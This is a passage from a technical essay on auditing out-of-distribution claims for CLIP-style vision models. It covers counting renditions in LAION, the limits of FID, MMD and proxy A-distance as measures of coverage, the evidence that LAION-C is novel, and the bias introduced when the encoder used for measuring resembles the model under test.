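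| ImageNet-Train | 36.0% | 89.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

By the strict count, the pruned set still has about 12 million renditions, roughly three-quarters of those in LAION-200M. The share of renditions in LAION-200M is about 20 times that in ImageNet-Train by the strict count and 12 times by the default count.

The hand labels suggest that even the default count is too low. The annotator called 26.2% of the sample renditions, nearly twice the 13.9% that the classifiers found. Low recall explains most of the gap between the hand labels and the strict count. Dividing out the misses gives

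true share ≈ (share labelled rendition) × precision / recall = 7.9% × 0.98 / 0.35 ≈ 22%,

or 19% with the recall of 41% measured on the test set. LAION-200M would then contain some 38 to 44 million renditions, or 52 million if the hand-labelled share is right, compared with 16 million by the strict count. The strict count is a reasonable lower bound, but it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate of how many renditions CLIP trained on.

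The rest of the gap may come from the sample. The same correction puts natural images at 61% to 68%, but they make up only 48.8% of the hand-labelled images, which also include more renditions than the corrected counts imply. The study describes the sample as random, but it had to supply exactly 1,000 images of each class for both the validation and the test set. Extra labelling of the rarer classes would produce this pattern, as would classifiers that behave differently on the rest of LAION. An auditor can avoid this doubt by labelling a plain random sample and reporting its composition before adding images to balance the classes.

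### Estimate what slipped through

Precision on the test set was 95%, which suggests that 5% of LAION-Natural, about 2.8 million images, is not natural. The 98% precision on the validation set would mean about 1.1 million, but the test figure is fairer because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tuned the threshold on the validation set.

Both figures need a correction, because precision depends on how common the classes are. Two-thirds of the images in the validation and test sets are not natural, compared with 51.2% of the hand-labelled sample, so the classifier had more chances to make a false match there than in LAION. Let p be the measured precision, π₀ the share of natural images in the set where it was measured, and π their share in the data to be filtered. The precision to expect is

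p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) · k), with k = [(1 − π) / π] / [(1 − π₀) / π₀].

With π₀ = 1/3 and π = 0.488, k is about 0.525, which nearly halves the number of false matches for each true one.

| | From validation set | From test set |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 98% | 95% |
| Other images in LAION-Natural, uncorrected | 1.1 million | 2.8 million |
| Corrected precision | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Other images in LAION-Natural, corrected | 0.6 million | 1.5 million |

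The correction assumes that the classifier accepts the same fraction of non-natural images in LAION as in the labelled sets. That is plausible here, because renditions and ambiguous images are about equally common in both. But the test figure is based on only about 23 errors, so sampling error alone could put the corrected number anywhere between 0.9 and 2.1 million. If natural images make up over 60% of LAION-200M, as the corrected counts suggest, the estimate falls to about 0.9 million. The second classifier also rejected some images that the first had accepted, which should lower the estimate a little further. One million is a reasonable rounded estimate, though some of those images are ambiguous rather than clear renditions.

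LAION-Natural has a smaller share of non-natural images than ImageNet. In the hand-labelled sample of ImageNet-Val, 1.6% of the images were renditions and 5.0% were ambiguous. If ImageNet-Train is similar, 6.6% of it, or about 85,000 images, is not natural. The share in LAION-Natural is only 1% to 3%, but that amounts to roughly 7 to 18 times as many images. An auditor should report both the share and the number, because the relevant comparison depends on whether a model learns a style from its share of the training data or from the number of examples.

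### Check the test sets as well

If a test set of sketches contains photographs, a model can classify some of its images correctly without recognizing any sketches. The hand labels show that most of the standard test sets mix domains to some degree. The last column gives the number of images left after Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict classifiers to remove everything outside the intended domain.

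| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 93.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 17,864 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 94.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 3,604 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 97.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3,244 of 7,500 |
| ObjectNet | 91.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 9,347 of 18,574 |
| DomainNet-Real | 83.6% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 60,148 of 175,327 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 93.7% | 1.4% | 34,564 of 50,889 |
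| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 85.9% | 11.9% | 15,847 of 30,000 |
| DomainNet-Painting | 10.1% | 79.5% | 10.4% | 36,020 of 75,759 |
| DomainNet-Clipart | 4.8% | 93.3% | 1.9% | 30,536 of 48,833 |
| DomainNet-Infograph | 13.4% | 72.0% | 14.6% | 14,957 of 53,201 |
| DomainNet-Sketch | 2.4% | 94.2% | 3.4% | 48,974 of 70,386 |
| DomainNet-Quickdraw | 0% | 100% | 0% | 59,353 of 172,500 |

DomainNet's photographs, paintings and infographics are the most mixed, with more than 10% from the opposite domain. ImageNet-A is the purest set of natural images in the table, as its collection method would suggest.

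Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list ImageNet-R among the sets with at least 5% of images from the opposite domain. This holds under the default classifiers, which label 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, but the annotator found only 2.2%. The test set's main impurity is ambiguous images, such as tattoos on visible skin, which make up 11.9% of it.

Cleaning removes far more images than those from the wrong domain. ImageNet-Val loses 64% of its images, although only 6.6% of the sampled images were not natural, and ObjectNet loses about half. The remaining images are those the classifiers rate as most typical of their domain, and they may well be easier or harder to recognize than the rest. The cleaned sets also have a different mix of classes, which the study did not control for. An auditor should therefore publish scores on both the original and the cleaned versions. If the test set is small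 enough, cleaning it by hand avoids the problem.

### How strict "strictly OOD" is

LAION-Natural probably contains several hundred thousand to two million images that don't count as natural under its own handbook. The abstract of the 2024 study describes the new training sets as strictly OOD to the corresponding test sets in style, which, taken literally, is too strong for LAION-Natural.

Even a perfect classifier would leave some small flat graphics in LAION-Natural, because the handbook counts walking signals, logos on products and photographs with text as natural. A model can learn from a walking signal that a plain silhouette stands for a person, which is part of what it needs to read a drawing. A stricter handbook could exclude such images, but cities, shops and clothes are full of graphics, so the remaining photographs would be an unusual sample of the world.

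How accurate the description is also depends on the test set. The strict classifiers classify 0.09% of DomainNet's doodles as natural. For ImageNet-Sketch the figure is 1.2%, but the annotator found 4.9% natural images there, so many of the images classified as natural may be real black-and-white photographs. For ImageNet-R it is 3.6%, more than the 2.2% that the annotator called natural. Since the classifiers' recall is around 40%, the natural images they correctly identify should make up only about 1% of ImageNet-R. The other 2.6% are probably renditions and ambiguous images that look like photographs, most likely toys and sculptures with real surface texture. If LAION has similar pictures, some of them are now in LAION-Natural.

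LAION-Natural contains very few doodles or line drawings, and CLIP models trained on it do far worse on renditions than models trained on equally large random samples of LAION-200M. The training set is less well separated from ImageNet-R. It would be more accurate to describe an estimated 97% to 99% of its images as natural by a texture-based definition, and to note that this definition admits logos and signs.

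## When a single distance between whole datasets misleads

A single distance between the training set and the test set measures how the two differ as a whole, but an OOD claim usually depends on whether any part of the training set resembles the test set. Computing the distance is much less work than counting the renditions in the training set, because the standard distances need no labels for content or style, while counting renditions takes a handbook, days of labelling and a trained classifier.

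### Three common distances

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) comes from research on image generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, ran real and generated images through Inception-v3, a recognition network, and kept two summaries of each set of embeddings: the mean m and the covariance C, which records how the entries vary together. FID treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and computes

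FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In their tests, FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces.

Because FID uses only the mean and covariance, it is 0 for any two collections that share them. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. Estimates of FID also depend on the number of images, and the resulting error can make the more distant dataset appear closer. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructed two distributions with true distances of 1,123.0 and 1,114.8 from a third. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the order was right in all 100. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) concludes that FID is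 most trustworthy when the encoder, image preprocessing, sample sizes and task are controlled.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of many functions instead of just means and covariances. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference that any function f from a chosen family can produce between its average on one collection and its average on the other. For the usual families, a formula replaces the search for f:

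MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)].

Here x and x′ are random items from one collection, y and y′ are random items from the other, E is the average, and the kernel k scores how similar two items are. MMD² is the sum of the average similarities within each collection, minus twice the average similarity between them.

The kernel determines which differences count. A polynomial kernel of degree two detects only differences in mean and covariance, so, like FID, it misses any others. A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²), gives a distance of zero only if the two distributions are identical, but its width w sets the scale at which differences affect the distance most.

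The proxy A-distance relies on a classifier. The auditor labels training images 0 and test images 1, trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its error ε on the other half. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) gives the formula

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

The proxy A-distance between two datasets is 0 if a classifier trained to tell them apart does no better than guessing, and 2 if it makes no mistakes. Experiments on web collections showed that a network can separate datasets by traces of image resolution, so a value near 2 doesn't show that the images differ in content or style.

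### What the theory promises

The proxy A-distance has a theory behind it, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) set out in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a family H of two-class classifiers, such as all linear ones, and bound the error of any classifier h in it on the target domain T (the test data) by its error on the source domain S (the training data):

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

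The distance d_HΔH is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any one classifier in H can achieve. If the distance and λ are both small, a classifier that does well on the training data will also do well on the test data.

The bound only limits how high the test error can be, so a large distance doesn't imply a high error. λ matters as much as the distance, and estimating it takes labelled test data. If the same pictures have different correct labels in the two domains, λ is large even when the distance is zero.

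Nor does the proxy A-distance supply the number that the bound needs. A trained classifier may not be the best in its family, so its error gives a lower estimate of the distance, while a guarantee requires an upper one. Working from samples adds another term,

4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′],

where d measures the flexibility of the family, m′ is the number of unlabelled items from each domain, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers (d = 1,601) and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With m′ = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

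In the experiments, classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews, so the distances were useful for ranking training sets. They were less useful as numerical forecasts of error, which the bound was not intended to provide. Even after the sampling term and λ were dropped, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss, for classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing.

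### Distance is not coverage

Suppose each image is a single number, and the test set follows N(4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Training set A is 90% N(0, 1) and 10% N(4, 1), so a tenth of it comes from the test distribution. Training set B is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25, and hardly overlaps with the test data.

In one dimension, FID is (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ is the standard deviation. Set A has mean 0.4 and variance 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 2.44, so its standard deviation is 1.56. The distances are

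A: (4 − 0.4)² + (1 − 1.56)² ≈ 13.3
B: (4 − 2)² + (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 4.6.

Measured by FID, B is much closer to the test set than A is. Yet 84% of the test data lie above 3, and a million items from A would include about 85,000 in that range, compared with about 32 in a million from B. The table gives the other distances, computed from the exact distributions.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Closer to the test set |
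|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 13.3 | 4.6 | B |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 | A |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel of width 4 | 0.55 | 0.22 | B |
| Proxy A-distance, best single cut-off | 1.72 | 1.83 | A |
| Training items above 3, per million | 85,000 | 32 | A |

The Gaussian approximation does not explain FID's result. FID approximates the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared distance that items would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For A, the exact value is between 13.3 and 14.4, because nine-tenths of the items have to move by about 4 and the remaining tenth are already in place.

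Either A or B can be closer under MMD, depending on the width of the kernel. A is slightly closer under the proxy A-distance, but if A contained 1% test-like data instead of 10%, its distance would rise to 1.89 and B would be closer again.

A short calculation shows why these distances barely register coverage. If a share p of the training set D follows the test distribution T and the rest follows some other distribution R, then D = (1 − p)R + pT, and

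MMD(D, T) = (1 − p) · MMD(R, T).

Test-like data thus lower the MMD only in proportion to their share. By the strict count, 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions. Even if they were distributed exactly like a test set of renditions, deleting all 16 million would raise the MMD to that test set by less than 9%, while a model trained without them might lose far more than 9% of its ability to recognize drawings.

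Coverage can also give a better guarantee than distance. If the labels are consistent, the error on all of D is at least p times the error on its test-like part, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / p.

A classifier with 1% error on set A can have at most 10% error on the test data, but the distance-based bound on its test error would be at least 87%.

For an OOD claim, it is therefore better to measure how close the nearest training items are to the test data, or to count the training items that belong to the test domain. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) takes the first approach with augmentations, the altered copies of images that developers often train on. Its minimal sample distance compares a test corruption with the augmentations closest to it. Models did better on corruptions that were closer to their augmentations. Several recent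 augmentations that had raised scores on ImageNet-C helped much less on corruptions that looked different from those in ImageNet-C.

### The evidence that LAION-C is new

Mintun's result concerned alterations that developers had added on purpose, but web-scraped training sets also contain ImageNet-C's corruptions by accident. LAION-C, the replacement that Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, applies six synthetic distortions, at five strengths each, to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes:

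- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the photograph sideways and misaligns its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

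Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is more OOD than ImageNet-C for models trained on LAION. One is the search mentioned earlier, which easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. This is good evidence against ImageNet-C being OOD, since a single example disproves the claim that a corruption is absent. It isn't evidence about LAION-C, for which they report no such search. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, so LAION probably contains some of both, though perhaps in milder forms than LAION-C's.

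Another kind of evidence is difficulty. The same models score much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. This argument is partly circular, because a high score on an OOD benchmark should show that a model generalizes well, but it could equally show that the benchmark was not OOD. OpenAI's ViT-L, a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, scores 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

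Images can also be hard for reasons other than novelty. Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than chance. To check that the benchmark was solvable, they then fine-tuned a larger network on 336,000 images with the same distortions. At the highest strength, its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of the initial difficulty came from unfamiliarity. On Mosaic it rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%, which suggests that many of those images have lost too much information to be recognized, even when the distortion is familiar. The gain from fine-tuning is thus a better sign of novelty than the initial score. A control would improve it further, because fine-tuning on ImageNet-C's corruptions might also raise scores on them.

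*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) more openly defines novelty by difficulty. It calls a test image "out-of-pretraining" if the embeddings of the image and its correct label have low cosine similarity in a CLIP model before fine-tuning. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the nearest LAION image did, which is partly to be expected because CLIP classifies images by the same kind of similarity. The split can help test whether fine-tuning teaches a model anything new, but it does not show what was in the pretraining data. An image with many copies in LAION could count as out-of-pretraining if their captions never named the object.

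The last piece of evidence is that the FID between LAION and LAION-C is about 70, while the FID between LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40. Li and colleagues computed both with a CLIP encoder, which adds circularity because some of the tested models are also CLIP models. The two figures also lack a reference point, such as the FID between LAION and the same photographs without distortion. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises with the strength of even ordinary blur and noise, so LAION-C might score higher because its distortions are stronger, not because they are rarer.

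FID would also miss a small share of similar images. If 1% of LAION-400M (4 million images) looked like LAION-C, the part of the FID that comes from the means would be only about 2% lower than if none did.

Together, the three kinds of evidence show that LAION-C is harder than ImageNet-C and further from the average LAION image. Its distortions are plausibly rare in LAION, but this has not been established. An auditor could check by searching LAION for the nearest neighbours of images with each distortion, or by training a classifier to recognize each distortion and running it over LAION.

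### Models against people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and collected 11,400 answers. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They practised on other distortions first, so that the ones in the test would be new to them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths for the best person and the best listed model not fine-tuned on LAION-C.

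| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Across all six distortions, the best single model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average participant. The best participants were still ahead on Mosaic and level with the best model on Glitched. Models were slightly ahead on Vertical Lines and far ahead on the other three. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed models on distorted images.

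Li and colleagues note that models may rely partly on the background, since Stickers hides about 92% of the object at its highest strength. Using the background would still be a way to cope with an unfamiliar distortion, though it differs from how people do it.

EVA-G's lead is weaker evidence of OOD generalization than it looks, because its main training set was a collection of about 30 million images other than LAION. Its training also hid patches of each image and taught the network to fill them in, which resembles recognizing an object behind stickers. The four listed models trained this way score 35% to 53% on Stickers, while the other four vision transformers score 18% to 25%. The best LAION-trained model in the comparison averages 57.3% across the six distortions, about 2 points above the best human scores.

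## Check that the measure does not depend on the model being tested

Li and colleagues and the 2023 pruning study both measured similarity with a CLIP network and then tested CLIP models. A result obtained this way may partly reflect what the two networks have in common, even though the claim is about what the training data contain. The problem differs depending on whether an auditor compares accuracy with similarity or deletes similar images and retrains the model.

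### How a fall in accuracy gets built in

The extreme case, in which the evaluated model's own embeddings define similarity, shows the mechanism most clearly.

1. The auditor uses the model under test to embed a cluttered test sketch of a dog and all the training images.
2. The model has learned little about cluttered sketches, so the sketch's embedding mostly reflects the shading and the background.
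3. The training set has a clean drawing of the same breed, and its embedding does reflect the dog. The two embeddings point in different directions, and the auditor records a low nearest-neighbour similarity, although a person would call the drawings alike.
4. The model mislabels the sketch, again because the embedding carries little information about the dog.
5. Over many such sketches, low similarity goes with low accuracy, and the auditor concludes that the model fails on images far from its training data.

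Here "far from the training data" partly means "poorly represented by this model", and models usually do badly on images that they represent poorly.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose measured similarity is r + q, where r is how much the nearest training image really resembles the test image and q is how well the model represents the test image. Suppose also that accuracy rises one for one with q and does not depend on r at all. If r and q vary independently, a line through accuracy plotted against measured similarity has the slope

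Var(q) / (Var(r) + Var(q)).

With equal variances, the slope is 0.5 even though real resemblance has no effect. Switching to another encoder replaces q in the measurement with that encoder's quality, q′. If q′ has the same variance as q and correlates with it at ρ, the slope is multiplied by ρ. Switching to a closely related network with ρ = 0.8 would therefore remove only a fifth of the artefact.

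The error can also go the other way. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searches ImageNet and part of LAION for "CLIP-blind pairs", images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in a CLIP network but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two images can look very different. If CLIP confused a test image with a training image in this way, the test image would have a high nearest-neighbour similarity, but CLIP might still answer wrongly, which would flatten the curve. A benchmark built from these pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number and viewpoint. A fine-tuned CLIP in *un²CLIP* (2025) does better on this benchmark than the original CLIP. Researchers can still find such pairs, and *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) trains newer models on images that are close in CLIP's space and far apart in DINO's.

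In pruning, the main danger is a pair of images that look alike but have distant embeddings, the reverse of a CLIP-blind pair. The auditor's search misses the match, so the training image stays in the dataset and the retrained model can learn from it. If accuracy stays high, the auditor credits generalization. Measuring the pruned dataset again with the same encoder cannot reveal the missed match, because the auditor has already deleted every training image above the similarity limit for that encoder.

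### Two encoders delete different images

CLIP and DINO usually differ in both training data and training method. To separate these effects, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Data or Language Supervision*, 2025) trained both from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images, though CLIP also received the captions. With a simple classifier on top, the two had similar ImageNet accuracy (65.8% and 66.4%).

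Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. They found some that only CLIP placed close together and others that only DINO did. The CLIP pairs tended to show the same kind of object, or the same written text, in different styles. The DINO pairs tended to share colours or a visual style, and DINO was less sensitive to changes in orientation. A difference in similarity scale cannot explain these results, because it would leave the order of the pairs intact, and the two networks rank some pairs in opposite order.

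Suppose an auditor wants to remove every training image that is closer to the dog sketch than ImageNet's nearest image is. The cutoff is 0.60 with a CLIP-like encoder and 0.55 with a DINO-like one. All the numbers are invented, but the pattern follows Liu and colleagues' findings.

| Training image | CLIP-like encoder | DINO-like encoder | Which encoder deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another pencil sketch of a dog | 0.78 | 0.74 | Both |
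| Watercolour of a dog | 0.70 | 0.41 | CLIP-like |
| The test sketch itself, turned on its side | 0.57 | 0.80 | DINO-like |
| Pencil sketch of a chair | 0.48 | 0.66 | DINO-like |
| Photograph of a street | 0.20 | 0.15 | Neither |

A dataset pruned with one encoder can pass that encoder's check and still contain images that are too similar to the test sketch by another encoder. After pruning with the CLIP-like encoder, the highest remaining similarity is 0.57 by that encoder, which is within the limit, but 0.80 by the DINO-like encoder, because a rotated copy of the test sketch remains. Pruning with the DINO-like encoder leaves the watercolour, which passes that encoder's check with a similarity of 0.41 but fails the CLIP-like encoder's check with 0.70.

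An encoder's family is a poor guide to what the encoder misses. In the small synthetic test described earlier, DINOv2, a later DINO network, favoured objects over style, nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with DINO. Their DINO was trained on far fewer images, and they picked pairs from the extremes. An auditor should therefore look at pairs on which the two encoders in use disagree.

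### How closely the encoder and the model are related

Dependence is a matter of degree. The table runs roughly from most to least exposed.

| What measures resemblance | Example | What it shares with the evaluated model |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model's own starting network | Teterwak and colleagues' split of test images | Everything learned before fine-tuning |
| Another network of the same family | The 2023 pruning study | Training objective and much of the data |
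| A related network, checked against human labels | The 2024 domain classifier | The same, but the labels expose its errors |
| A network with another objective and other data | DINOv2, for a CLIP model | Mainly the web as a source of images |
| No trained network | File hashes | Nothing |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) measured similarity with CLIP ViT-B/16+ and retrained CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into larger patches, from scratch. No retrained model was therefore tested using distances from its own embeddings. But both networks learned to match images to captions from overlapping data, and captions rarely mention details such as which way a drawing faces, so both may miss the same resemblances. Any matches that ViT-B/16+ missed would have helped keep accuracy high after pruning, biasing the result toward the study's conclusion that close matches do not explain most of CLIP's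 performance. The researchers believe they removed the vast majority of highly similar images but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they removed all.

Their check with a larger CLIP network, described earlier, used nearest neighbours in ImageNet-Train. It gave rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, which compare only the order of the test images. The correlation for ImageNet-Sketch was 0.87. If the two sets of similarities roughly follow a joint normal distribution, about 16% of the sketches, or 8,000, are in the closer half under one encoder and in the farther half under the other.

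The correlations show good agreement, so the results are not mostly noise from one particular network. But the check covers only ImageNet-Train, which sets the similarity limit for each test image. The deletions happen in LAION, and the check does not show whether the larger network would have deleted the same images there. It also cannot detect a weakness that all CLIP networks share, because two networks that miss the same matches will still agree.

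A more informative check would compare which images are deleted. The auditor can find the LAION images that each of two unrelated encoders would delete, then report the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example above, the encoders share one deletion out of four.

The effect of a shared encoder varies, and *General Classification for Digital Knowledge* (2026) reports a rare measurement of it for text. The project builds a subject classification from embeddings, then uses embeddings to score how well the classification places works. Across three text encoders, the score was higher when the same encoder was used for both steps, by 0.026 on held-out works and by 0.075 on 500 books (an average of 0.806 versus 0.731). The real advantage could be larger, since all the scores come from embeddings and the three encoders may share some tendencies.

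### Shared labels can distort a distance

An encoder and a model can be related even if their architectures are quite different. FID, the distance between image collections from the previous section, normally uses Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize ImageNet's classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined which parts of an image affect FID. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In comparisons of generated portraits with real ones, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where Inception-v3 detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

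They then lowered FID without changing any images. They drew a sample of 50,000 from 250,000 generated images, choosing the sampling probabilities so that the sample's Inception features matched those of the real images. FID for the portraits fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major improvement, but the selected images looked no better. The table shows how much the same selection lowered the Fréchet distance computed with other networks.

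| Network | How it learned | Fall for portraits | Range over five image collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 66% | 42–72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 37% | 17–42% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | 13% | 6–17% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 4% | 4–11% |

Checking the result only with ResNet-50 would have seemed to confirm it, but the two networks agree because both learned to separate the same classes. In another comparison, CLIP's distance fell by about 40% when the images visibly improved, which is evidence against the explanation that it is just less sensitive.

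The problem also occurs when nobody is trying to lower the score. The image generator Projected FastGAN learned with help from a network already trained on ImageNet. Its FID was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but it produced more distorted faces. Ranking the two generators by the distance computed with CLIP gave the same order as people's judgments. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking any improvement in FID with a network not trained on ImageNet's labels.

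Recent work on image generators applies this advice more systematically because developers now train generators to minimize such distances directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports distances in six networks' features, each divided by the distance for real validation images. Before being trained to minimize these distances, one generator scored 2 times the reference distance with Inception-v3 and 23 times with CLIP, which the study kept out of training as an independent check. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses three networks in training and reports a separate average for three others. An audit of training data can likewise report one result for encoders related to the evaluated model and another for unrelated ones. It should group the encoders by how they learned. The second study instead used SigLIP2 in training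 and held out CLIP, although both learn from captions.

### Alignment measures what a model has learned

Teterwak and colleagues tested a measure that depends on the model by design. They fine-tuned CLIP models on several labelled domains and tested them on a domain left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they gave each test image I two scores. Let f_I and f_T be CLIP's image and text networks, I_k the most similar image in LAION-400M, and T a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". With s for cosine similarity,

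image similarity = s(f_I(I), f_I(I_k)),
alignment = s(f_I(I), f_T(T)).

They sorted the test images into bins by each score and computed the fine-tuned model's accuracy in each bin. Accuracy rose only gently with image similarity, but with alignment it rose from almost zero in the lowest bins to nearly perfect in the highest. Their Alignment Hypothesis is that a model will do well on an image after fine-tuning if and only if the image's alignment was high beforehand.

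Both scores come from the evaluated model's own starting network. This circularity should have strengthened the link between image similarity and accuracy, but the link was still weak, so the effect of circularity is not always large. One likely reason is that a similar image helps little if its caption doesn't name the object. In one test collection, similarity to the fine-tuning images, which have proper labels, did predict accuracy well.

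Alignment predicts accuracy well because it is the same similarity that zero-shot CLIP uses to choose its answer, so a high score nearly implies that the model was right.

Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to divide DomainBed, a suite of five image collections, into two test sets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because many had the label written in the picture. Of the remaining images, those that scored 0.21 or higher went into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the others into DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to climb there, so the boundary depends on a tested model's results. The table shows average accuracy over the five collections.

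| Model | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| CLIPood, the best single fine-tuning method | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

The last model trained on images from the test domain, so an unfamiliar domain cannot explain its gap. By that comparison, more than half of CLIPood's gap may come from images that are harder. Teterwak and colleagues found that the object in low-alignment images is often small or surrounded by other things. The comparison is imperfect because the last model also started from CLIP and may have kept some of CLIP's weaknesses.

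Teterwak and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which learned without captions, on the split made with CLIP, after fine-tuning it with another method. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, its accuracy was 28.5 points lower on the OOP images than on the IP images, compared with 30.7 points lower for the CLIP model. They take this as a sign that the split is useful for more than one network, and suggest that both networks learned from similar web data. A simpler explanation is also possible, that many OOP images are hard for any network.

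The label "out-of-pretraining" (OOP) is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the images were absent from the training data. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, CLIP correctly classified 905 of the 1,065 OOP images (85%) before any fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues also found exact copies of some PACS images in LAION. They make no claim about how alignment arises.

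Worse, using alignment to define OOD could count successful generalization as in-distribution. Suppose a CLIP model has never trained on a sketch but recognizes the dog sketch from what it learned about photographs. The sketch would probably have high alignment and go into the "in-pretraining" set, even though an OOD test should detect this kind of success. The better a model generalized, the fewer of its successes would remain in the OOD part of the test.

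### What is new to the model, and what is new in the data

The best argument for model-based measures is that some questions are about the model itself. A company deciding when to distrust a deployed classifier, or which images to label next, needs to know which images are unfamiliar to that classifier. An image can be unfamiliar in this sense even if the training set contains a thousand copies of it, because the model may have learned nothing useful from them. Similarity judgements made by people or by another network could miss this, so for these questions the model's own representation is the right basis for the measure.

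TerraIncognita, the DomainBed collection of wildlife camera photographs, is a good example. On its OOP images, CLIPood scored 19.9% after training on other cameras, while a model that also trained on the test camera scored 83.2%, so the images are recognizable. Low alignment picked out animals that CLIP had not learned to recognize, and fine-tuning on other cameras did little to help. This is useful to someone developing a fine-tuning method, regardless of what LAION contains.

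An OOD claim is about the data. Two models trained on the same images have the same exposure, even if one learned more from them, so the same test images should count as OOD for both. If each model's own embeddings defined the OOD set, the models would be tested on different images. Teterwak and colleagues avoid this by using one fixed split for every method they compare. An auditor can still report alignment alongside model-independent similarity. For example, if a test image is a copy of a training image but has low alignment, the model may have trained on it without learning its label. A high-alignment image with no close neighbour in the training data by several unrelated measures is a candidate for real generalization.

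### Use measures that fail in different ways

The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurement with an encoder trained on different data and with a different objective. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) compares six encoders chosen to differ in objective, architecture and data source, because agreement among variants of one design could come from shared biases. But all six learned to relate images to text, so they may still share any weakness that comes from captions. When the model being tested is a CLIP model, it is better to also measure similarity with a copy detector and at least one encoder trained on images alone.

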